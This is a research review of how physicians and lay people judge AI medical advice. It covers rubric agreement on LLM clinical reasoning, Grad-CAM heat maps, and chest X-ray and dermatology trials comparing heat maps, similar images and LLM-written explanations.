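HealthBench criteria mostly concern the quality and safety of a reply, so they provide little evidence about agreement on reasoning. Other studies allow a closer comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five LLMs were correct. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians judged separately whether an answer matched the relevant evidence and whether it applied that evidence to the case. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) pooled physicians' scores from seven earlier studies, including scores on the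 19-point reasoning rubric from Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4.

| What physicians judged | Source | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | 80–89% | 0.56–0.66 |
| Whether it matched the evidence | *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | – | 0.64–0.81 |
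| Whether it applied the evidence to the case | *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | – | 0.48–0.69 |
| Emergency diagnosis, 0–5 scale | Buckley and colleagues | 88% within 1 point | 0.66 (weighted) |
| Written reasoning, R-IDEA | Buckley and colleagues | 77% within 1 point | 0.83 (weighted) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | Buckley and colleagues | 67% within a tenth of the scale | 0.92 (weighted) |

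The second and third rows are the fairest to compare because they come from the same study. In that study, physicians agreed less about how well an answer used its evidence than about whether it had the right evidence.

The last two rows don't necessarily contradict this, even though their reasoning rubrics have the highest kappas. These kappas are weighted, so two scores that nearly match count as partial agreement. They also rise when the answers vary widely in quality, because graders can easily tell a terrible answer from an excellent one. On the 19-point rubric, physicians still differed by more than a tenth of the scale on a third of the answers.

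Better rubrics do make grading more consistent. Graders using IDEA, the predecessor of R-IDEA, reached intraclass correlations (another measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.53 to 0.64 on different parts of a note, while a later study of R-IDEA reported 0.84. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared physicians and AI systems in simulated consultations, repeating ten of them with a second actor as the patient. Narrow criteria written for each case ranked the participants more consistently than several of the broad overall ratings.

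Little of the disagreement between physicians comes from some grading more strictly than others. In HealthBench, differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, while 82% was specific to the case or unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. They split on 13% when the only uncertainty was medical, the same as when there was none. Still, missing or ambiguous information explains just a few percent of the variation. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

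Omissions also divide graders. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that follows HealthBench's method, compared how two groups of physicians graded the same answers. The groups agreed somewhat more than HealthBench's physicians had, with an average macro-F1 (a measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect) of 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes. The worst disagreements often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something out, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. Some graders presumably filled the gap from their own knowledge, while others marked it as an omission.

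### What the scores leave out

Even perfect agreement between graders would not prove that a rubric measures reasoning. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening words of each case and asked for a full answer. With about 40 words, it earned at least 80% of the marks on each of the four cases scored with the 19-point rubric. One of these openings said little more than that a 63-year-old woman felt increasingly tired. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency or depression, but the actual diagnosis was pernicious anaemia. The exact marks are uncertain because the grader was an LLM trained to imitate physicians' scores, and it matched physicians on only 61% of answers with this rubric. Still, the result fits the researchers' suspicion that such rubrics reward good guesses. An LLM can collect many marks by listing plausible diagnoses with findings for and against each,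 even if it could not revise that list as the case unfolded.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed the existing instruments and found none that covers clinical reasoning as a whole. They found reasonable coverage of an answer's summary of the patient's problem and of its proposed diagnoses and treatment. Newer tests cover some of the rest. One, limited to maternal and child health, checks whether an LLM changes its diagnosis when a single decisive fact in the case changes. Another checks whether an LLM preserves the uncertainty in a clinical document, and in more than half of cases the models did not.

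Change over time is a larger gap in testing. The best available test, TIMER-Eval, checks whether an LLM puts events in the right order and recognises trends, but not whether it recognises when a later entry replaces an earlier one. If an allergy clinic had tested the woman last year and ruled out her penicillin allergy, amoxicillin would be acceptable. An LLM could list the allergy and the test result in the right order and still reject amoxicillin.

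A simple count of satisfied criteria can also hide dangerous omissions. In an experiment by Ismail and colleagues, cited in the review, LLMs met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety. Jiang and colleagues therefore want safety-critical omissions to cap the total score.

Their argument about faithfulness applies to every checklist. A grader can use one to verify what an answer states, but not why the LLM stated it. Suppose two LLMs write the same paragraph about pneumonia. One used all the findings, while the other matched the patient's age and first symptom to a typical case and then added the supporting facts. A grader who sees only the paragraph has to give both the same score, whatever the criteria. To tell the two apart, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing steps from the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.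 The review found only one clinical study that removed steps this way, and it used multiple-choice questions.

This limit matters more to an auditor than to a doctor with one patient. The doctor can still use a checklist to find out whether the AI's reasons are false or leave out a dangerous alternative.

### What physicians reward

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians grade analyses of nine cases to find out what physicians value when they judge reasoning. For each case, six LLMs and three physicians had questioned a simulated patient, made a diagnosis and proposed treatment. The researchers rewrote the analyses in a uniform style, which should have reduced the influence of polished writing. Graders scored each analysis on seven qualities and ranked the nine analyses of a case from best to worst.

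The physicians agreed moderately on how to rank the analyses. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.39 and 0.67 depending on the case. They agreed less on the analyses' separate qualities, with agreement falling below 0.3 in three cases.

Clinical acceptability influenced the rankings most, which is unsurprising because it is an overall judgement. The logic of the questions the patient was asked came second, ahead of the accuracy of the diagnosis. One grader complained that an LLM had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into an LLM and asks for a diagnosis sees no questioning, and so cannot judge the LLM on one of the features these physicians relied on most.

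Scores for sound reasoning correlated with scores for a correct diagnosis (0.76 in the pilot phase). Good reasoning should often lead to the right answer, but the graders could also see the reference answer, and people who know the diagnosis may find the reasoning that led to it more convincing. Clinicians have no reference answer when they judge AI advice. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the diagnosis that most others missed but could not support it coherently. A doctor who judged that advice by its reasoning might well have rejected the correct diagnosis.

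In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed four. The physicians rated the importance of earlier visits at 4.5 out of 5, and described following trends and reinterpreting old findings as new ones arrived. Those who used AI-written notes rated how well the notes matched their own reasoning at only 2.5. They said the notes often left out changes over time, uncertainty and competing diagnoses, and recorded conclusions better than the reasoning behind them. A cardiology fellow worried that AI summaries were too coherent and hid questions that were still open.

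The survey was about notes rather than diagnostic advice, and 23 of the 39 physicians rarely or never used AI-written notes. Physicians also leave much of their reasoning out of their own notes. Still, the complaint matches the gap in the rubrics, and it suggests that a smooth account of a patient's illness can be easier to believe because it omits conflicting evidence.

### A few minutes and no rubric

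A clinician with a few minutes has neither the rubric nor the key, and lacking the key probably matters more. She can make a rough one by deciding, before she reads the AI's answer, which dangerous diagnoses and contraindications she needs to rule out. For the woman with the knee replacement, that means considering a clot and checking her allergies. This advice follows from how graders catch omissions, but none of these studies tested it in a clinic. The clinician should also be wary of her overall impression that the reasoning is sound, since physicians with more time often disagree about that. Unlike the graders, she can ask the patient or order a test when information is missing.

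Clinicians may still recognise dangerous advice when their scores differ, because kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. Two physicians can both notice the allergy but give different scores for uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and split on borderline ones, though this is partly true by definition because the study measured quality by the physicians' own marks.

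Rubrics can still be useful for comparing AI systems when graders disagree about single answers. Averaging over hundreds of answers largely cancels out random differences between graders, but not habits they share, such as rewarding plausible guesses. This averaging doesn't help a clinician reading one answer about one patient.

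## Heat maps and written reasons on chest X-rays

Clinicians trying to diagnose a patient may use an AI's explanation quite differently from physicians who grade AI answers with a rubric and are looking for faults. Two experiments with chest X-rays tested this by giving clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and varying the explanation that came with it. The first, published in 2023, used heat maps from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The second, from 2024, compared heat maps with written reasons. The models are old, but later trials build on both designs.

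### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method for making heat maps that is still widely used. It works on a convolutional neural network, a type of image classifier that processes a picture in layers, and it has four steps:

1. The network processes the X-ray. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the picture.
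2. For one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, the software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the values in a grid rose slightly. The average change over the grid is the weight of that pattern.
3. The software multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together, square by square.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

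In symbols, with y for the pneumonia score and A^k for the k-th grid,

α_k = average of ∂y/∂A^k over all squares,

heat map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has only two patterns, haze and normal lung markings, and a grid of four squares:

| Part of the lungs | Haze (weight 0.5) | Normal markings (weight −1) | Total | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right upper | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
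| Left upper | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Right base | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left base | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The totals add up to −4, so the network has more evidence against pneumonia than for it. The heat map still shows a patch at the right base. Software usually scales the colours to each map's own maximum, so the patch would be bright red. Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values because they wanted to see only what supports a label. Maps that kept these values were worse at locating objects.

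A heat map therefore shows which regions raised the score, but not what the network detected there. A patch over the right lung base would look much the same whether the network had responded to pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue or fluid. Selvaraju and colleagues noticed this problem with a photograph of a cat. The map covered the cat but didn't show why the network had chosen the label "tiger cat". They had to combine Grad-CAM with a more detailed method to bring out the stripes and pointed ears. Maps of X-rays can also be very coarse. The classifier in the 2024 experiment produced 7-by-7 grids, so each square was at least five centimetres across on a full-size film.

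The only information the map adds to the score is where the evidence lies. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in a common type of network the totals, before the software removes the negative ones, add up to the score minus a constant. In the example they add up to −4, which is the score before the network adds that constant. A doctor who treats the score and the map as two separate reasons to believe in pneumonia is therefore counting the same evidence twice.

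One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that heat maps increased their confidence "because I can see what it saw". Another wanted the system to explain how it had reached its answer, which a heat map cannot do.

The original evidence that Grad-CAM helps people place their trust well also came from a different task, one closer to an auditor's work than a clinician's. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same prediction.

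### Heat maps from a biased model

In a trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would notice a heat map that was obviously in the wrong place. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers asked each participant to read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimate how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

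The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six had AI predictions, and one had advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that three of the six AI vignettes used a biased model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

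The biased models relied on features that should not have decided the diagnosis. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heat map from a model that the researchers had trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. It highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

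AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the accuracy in each condition:

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline for all participants) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The standard model with heat maps raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. The biased model without heat maps lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions patients did not have. Adding heat maps to the biased model recovered 2.3 of those points (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2), but this improvement was not statistically significant.

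Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps for both the standard model and the biased one. If the heat maps had simply made the advice more persuasive, they should have raised accuracy with the standard model but lowered it further with the biased one. It is more likely that most clinicians took little notice of them. A clinician who understood that the biased model's score depended on bones could have ignored it and returned to the baseline accuracy of 73%. Adding heat maps restored about a fifth of the accuracy lost from that baseline.

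These explanations failed even though they correctly showed that irrelevant parts of the image were driving the model's output. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model. An auditor who saw the same bones highlighted in hundreds of patients would have good evidence that the model was using a shortcut, but a clinician sees them highlighted once, while assessing a patient who is struggling to breathe and may well have pneumonia.

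### Four types of explanation

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written reasons. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

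Every participant saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the predictions. A language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports generated the written explanations. It received the classifier's finding, so it wrote in support of that finding whether or not the finding was present.

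Three experienced radiologists decided whether each piece of advice was right and rated explanation correctness from 1 to 7. An explanation could score well even when the AI was wrong, as long as it pointed to things in the image that would be relevant to the suggested finding. In the case of the woman with the knee replacement, "there is a shadow at the base of the right lung" would score well as a reason for pneumonia even if she had a clot. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median score, which gave four types:

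| Type | AI advice | Explanation correctness | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Low | The AI suggests atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the poor explanation helps participants notice the error |
| Confusing | Right | Low | The AI correctly identifies aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), but the poor explanation leads some participants to reject it |
| Misleading | Wrong | High | The AI suggests bleeding in the air sacs, and the good explanation leads participants to agree |
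| Convincing | Right | High | The AI correctly identifies pneumonia, and the good explanation helps participants accept it |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared once the researchers separated right advice from wrong.

When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Misleading text made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text alone than with a heat map and 5.7 points higher than with both, because participants tended to accept the advice despite the flaws in the text. Overall, text alone persuaded participants to agree with the AI more often, 67.3%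 of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Text and a heat map together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in revealing and convincing explanations. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with a heat map alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Confusing and misleading explanations, whose quality did not match that of the advice, lowered accuracy by 4.9 points with heat maps alone and by 3.9 points with text and heat maps together, though the second drop fell just short of significance.

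Over all cases, showing both did no better than showing no explanation, and a clinician cannot tell whether an explanation is convincing or misleading without knowing whether the AI is right. The results therefore do not mean that a hospital should always show both. The lack of overall benefit is partly due to how the researchers sorted the cases. The AI was right in 70% of them, but only about half of the explanations could count as high in correctness, so at least roughly 20 in every 100 cases had to be confusing. The combination would have a better chance with a system whose explanations were poor mainly when its answers were wrong.

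The evidence that combining heat maps with written reasons helps is also stronger than the evidence that clinicians over-rely on text. When Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, some differences were no longer significant, but the combination still helped when explanation and advice matched. The standard for right and wrong was uncertain, because pairs of radiologists agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.45 to 0.50) even after the researchers excluded the most disputed X-rays.

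### Preferred and useful explanations

After the experiment, participants ranked the four supposed AI systems. Text alone came first, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by text with a heat map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and the heat map alone (3.11). They estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Participants preferred text even though the radiologists who rated the explanations had generally scored it lower for correctness than the heat maps, and it led to the most mistakes when the advice was wrong.

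Participants rated individual explanations as more useful in cases they got right than in cases they got wrong, and this link was about equally strong for every type of explanation. When they correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. Some evidently took a strange map as a warning. Text explanations were not rated as more useful in these cases when they were less correct, with or without a heat map.

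In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several types of explanation. The physicians gave the highest ratings, including for clarity and completeness, to a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. Yet across all the types tested, half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses.

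### Why text persuaded

Kayser and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade because they sound assertive or human. Their experiment cannot confirm this because they did not vary the tone of the text. If assertive wording had been the main cause, participants might also have answered "definitely present" more often after reading written explanations, but the share of such answers did not differ significantly between explanation types.

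The way the system wrote its text may be another reason. The language component started from the classifier's answer, so it always produced text supporting that answer, often with a location, a size or a degree of severity, each of which a reader has to check against the image. Participants took 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text and 36.0 seconds without an explanation, and they spent no more time on explanations with low correctness than on those with high correctness. The extra seven seconds or so is enough to read a sentence or two but leaves little time to check the details.

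Explanations can persuade without being written as sentences. In an evaluation described in *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with an AI that could show scores for features of the nodule and typical examples of those features. These explanations raised the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right and made errors more likely when it was wrong. With only six radiologists, this is weak evidence, but the pattern matches what Kayser and colleagues found for text. Like the text, the feature scores gave radiologists medical reasons for the AI's answer, whereas a heat map gives only a location.

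### Would training have helped?

According to Healthcare Dive, the Michigan researchers suggested that heat maps did not protect clinicians because participants knew too little about AI and needed more experience with this kind of explanation. They also suggested that written descriptions might work better than images.

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues is evidence against the last suggestion, at least for text that argues for the AI's answer. Neither experiment tested text that instead explains what the coloured bones mean, such as "this score depends mainly on bone density, which is not a sign of pneumonia".

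A more serious objection is that two-thirds of the participants in the Michigan trial did not know that AI could be systematically biased against certain groups of patients. If the third who did know had all used the heat maps to reject the biased advice, and everyone else had ignored the maps, accuracy would have recovered about 3.8 of the 11.3 points lost. The actual recovery was 2.3 points, which is not far below that. The trial therefore shows that heat maps did not protect a typical group of hospital clinicians in 2022, but it cannot show that they would fail to protect clinicians who had learned how to read them.

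The missing lesson would also have been short. Every participant knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, but they may not have known that colour over the spine meant the spine had raised the score. After each X-ray, Kayser and colleagues' participants had to say how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. This gave them some practice in using explanations as a check, which may be why some of them learned to take a poor heat map as a warning.

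Other studies are less encouraging. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists used an AI to help them look for air around the lung. Adding a heat map raised the share of cases they caught from 64% to 65%, and they were still right about 84% of the healthy patients. The slight gain came from a newer type of map, while Grad-CAM maps brought no improvement. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people without AI expertise tried to predict an image classifier's answers. Heat maps improved their accuracy, but only to 60.7%. They did worse than chance when the classifier was wrong, predicting 46.9% of its false positives and 36.7% of its false negatives. None of these participants had been taught to look for errors in the maps, so training might help.

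Training can only help if the maps contain the information that readers need, and Chapagai and colleagues tested this without any readers. They trained two classifiers on X-rays from one US hospital, then tested each on more than 300,000 decisions from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how plausible each map looked by how strongly its colour was concentrated on the chest. They then compared random pairs of one correct and one wrong flag. For the convolutional network, the correct flag had the more concentrated map in 48% of pairs at the original hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi, compared with 50% expected by chance. A simpler signal, how far the score was above the threshold for flagging, was higher for the correct flag in 65%, 61% and 69% of pairs.

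This happens because of how Grad-CAM works. The model raises a confident false alarm only when it finds strong evidence for the disease somewhere in the image, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct diagnosis. A reader who distrusts colour outside the lungs would catch the Michigan team's biased models but miss most ordinary errors. A radiologist might do better than this measure by noticing colour on the wrong part of the lung. But the maps are imprecise even when the disease is present, so a map that misses the disease is a poor reason to reject the diagnosis. For 57.5% of findings in the Stanford images, the brightest point of the convolutional network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Other radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time.

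Marking the right place on an X-ray can still help clinicians who would not have found it themselves. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on a study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read X-rays significantly better with AI annotations. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This fits the theory of verification cost, because a mark saves the most effort for people who find the search hard.

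### Withholding advice instead of explaining it

Some of the same researchers later tried hiding unreliable predictions from clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states vignettes of respiratory failure with AI scores for the same three conditions. For about half of the clinicians, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the scores that were likely to do harm.

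For these conditions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who saw the message more often left out a treatment the patient needed, especially if they had not used AI at work before. They had all confirmed beforehand that they understood the message did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Some may have taken the missing score as reassurance anyway, much as Karraz and Shahin expect radiologists to do when an AI flags nothing.

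The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A hospital could not do this, and a real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. The best signal for this in Chapagai and colleagues' test was the classifier's confidence. Given one correct flag and one wrong one, confidence was higher for the correct flag less than 70% of the time.

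## Skin diagnosis by primary care physicians and by the public

Written reasons persuaded many of the people who read chest X-rays for Kayser and colleagues, but everyone in that experiment had some medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study of people with a much wider range of knowledge. It showed pictures of skin and AI advice to 623 members of the public, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the preprint of December 2025 gives the detailed figures.

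### Four kinds of support

Members of the public had the simpler task. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, they each classified 12 pictures as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of them. The physicians and students also saw 12 pictures each, but they could type in any diagnosis and gave up to three per picture. Most of their pictures showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. They had no medical history and could not examine the patients.

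The AI was right about 79% of the time on the pictures shown to the physicians and students. The researchers chose those pictures to raise its accuracy to that level. In testing, it had averaged only 48% accuracy on the four main conditions, so the 79% figure overstates its ability.

Each participant received one of four kinds of support, chosen at random:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation
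- a heat map made with Grad-CAM
- three similar pictures with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a short text by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process pictures

A separate classifier made the diagnoses. The researchers then sent GPT-4V the picture and the classifier's answer and asked for the reason for that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its text could not show what had produced the answer. If the classifier had responded to a ruler at the edge of the photograph, GPT-4V would still have written about the colour and border of the mole. The researchers also instructed it to give only reasons, in a few bullet points, so it had no way to say that the picture did not fit the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the text sound more confident.

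### Text and the public

The public's accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. That average combines a gain when the advice was right with a larger loss when it was wrong, and the text increased both the gain and the loss. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Support | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
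| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, text made right advice about 1.6 times as influential and wrong advice about 1.4 times as influential, which is close to pure persuasion. Neither of the first two columns differs significantly between text and prediction alone, but the gap between the columns is 11.3 points wider with text (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 21.6).

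Text had the best overall result because the AI was right on five out of six pictures. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, those who read the text would do worse than with no AI.

The quality of the text made little difference to its influence. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for correctness and for how much they supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than a heat map and 9 points more than similar pictures. Kayser and colleagues had found much the same with X-rays, where participants accepted correct advice despite flaws in the text. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that lay people even found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

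GPT-4V rarely invented anything in the misleading texts. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other, and cited the colour and border. A lay person who checked these claims against the picture could find some support for all of them, because harmless moles can be irregular too. The explanation is easy to check, but checking it does not help a reader tell a melanoma from an odd-looking mole. GPT-4V also often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, which makes it even easier for a reader to find what the text describes.

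Almost all of the public's improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore reduced false alarms but didn't help people find more cancers. Patients who have taken wrong advice also make extra work for doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, describes patients who arrive convinced of an AI's diagnosis, so the doctor has to persuade them it is wrong as well as make the correct one.

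### Physicians and the right advice

The physicians' task was very hard. Without AI, their top choice was right 11.5% of the time, and the right diagnosis was among their three choices 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. Text was the least helpful kind of support on both measures.

| Support | Gain in top choice (points) | Gain in top three (points) |
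|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar pictures | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| LLM text | 17.7 | 36.9 |

Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. For the top choice, this is true on average, and they scored 8.1 points lower with text than with the prediction alone. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better. For the top three choices, clinicians did best with heat maps. The study gives no good reason to think that explanations help physicians with this task, but it can't show that text makes them perform worse either.

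If the text did hold physicians back, it made the AI's advice less persuasive. When the AI was right, physicians who saw text gained about 10 points less than those who saw only the prediction, although this difference was not significant either. A physician who sees a list of signs, rather than only a label, may notice one that does not fit the picture and reject a correct diagnosis. Text can do better with specialists, as a later experiment that gave radiologists step-by-step explanations found.

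Physicians also left much of the advice unused. Anyone who copied the AI's answers would have been right about 79% of the time, but the physicians' top choice was right only about 33% of the time. Their three choices included the right diagnosis about 60% of the time, so they seem to have often added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. That is a reasonable way to treat a suggestion from an unfamiliar system. It is also less harmful than what happened in the study by Küper and colleagues, where dermatologists almost never changed their minds, because in a clinic a diagnosis in second place can still lead to the right test.

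Text helped physicians in one way, by bringing their confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, so physicians who were more accurate with text also tended to be more confident. This held even when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of support weakened the link. Xu and colleagues think physicians were wary of LLM text and therefore thought harder about it. They may be right, but a correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies only about 26 data points, presumably one per physician. For the public, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

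### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians, and this finding attracted the most attention. Their accuracy on pictures with wrong advice changed by about two points at most, whatever support they saw. Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall", but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

Physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could not fall far. Members of the public started at about 70% and lost 21.1 points when given wrong advice with text, or around 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by only 3.5 points.

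A fall that small would be almost impossible to detect. We can measure how the advice changed physicians' answers only for those who answered before they saw it. They made up about half of the 153, and each saw wrong advice on two or three pictures, which gives around 190 judgements. About 22 of these (11.5%) were right at first. That is five or six right answers for each of the four kinds of support, and losing 30% of them would mean losing one or two. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is calculated from these answers, and there are far too few to tell whether text makes physicians give up a right answer.

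Accuracy also misses the most likely form of over-reliance in a task this hard, which is switching from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a picture shows Lyme disease, the physician first writes "eczema", and the AI suggests pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. A physician who switches to pityriasis rosea has accepted wrong advice, but accuracy stays the same. Unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so almost nine in ten first answers were wrong. To find out whether physicians resisted wrong advice, one would have to count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever their first answer was.

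The contrast between physicians and the public is also hard to interpret because the two groups did different tasks and read different texts. GPT-4V wrote for medical readers in the physicians' task and for lay readers in the public's. The 320 medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians with the same support. They followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

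Xu and colleagues counted how many physicians and students were "deferential", meaning they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

These results make it unlikely that the physicians' apparent resistance came only from the difference in tasks. But the measure cannot distinguish someone who follows bad advice from someone who doesn't know the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each picture would still misdiagnose all two or three pictures that came with wrong advice about three-quarters of the time. Students who know less dermatology would do so more often, so they would look more deferential even if they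 never read the advice.

The same problem affects another finding, that deferential physicians were 19.4 points less accurate than the others before they saw any advice. In Zewe's article, the lead researcher concludes that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled. This is plausible, but a physician had to get at least one difficult picture right to count as non-deferential, so that group was bound to contain the better diagnosticians.

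Columbia DBMI makes the stronger claim that resilience scaled directly with clinical experience. Physicians and students with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, by 16.4 points. For those with more than 20 years, the difference was 3.1 points and might have been zero. These results don't show a steady rise in resilience with experience, though too few participants had practised for more than 20 years to show that it fades late in a career.

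### Expertise in other studies

Research on other specialties suggests that experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice whether or not it was right.

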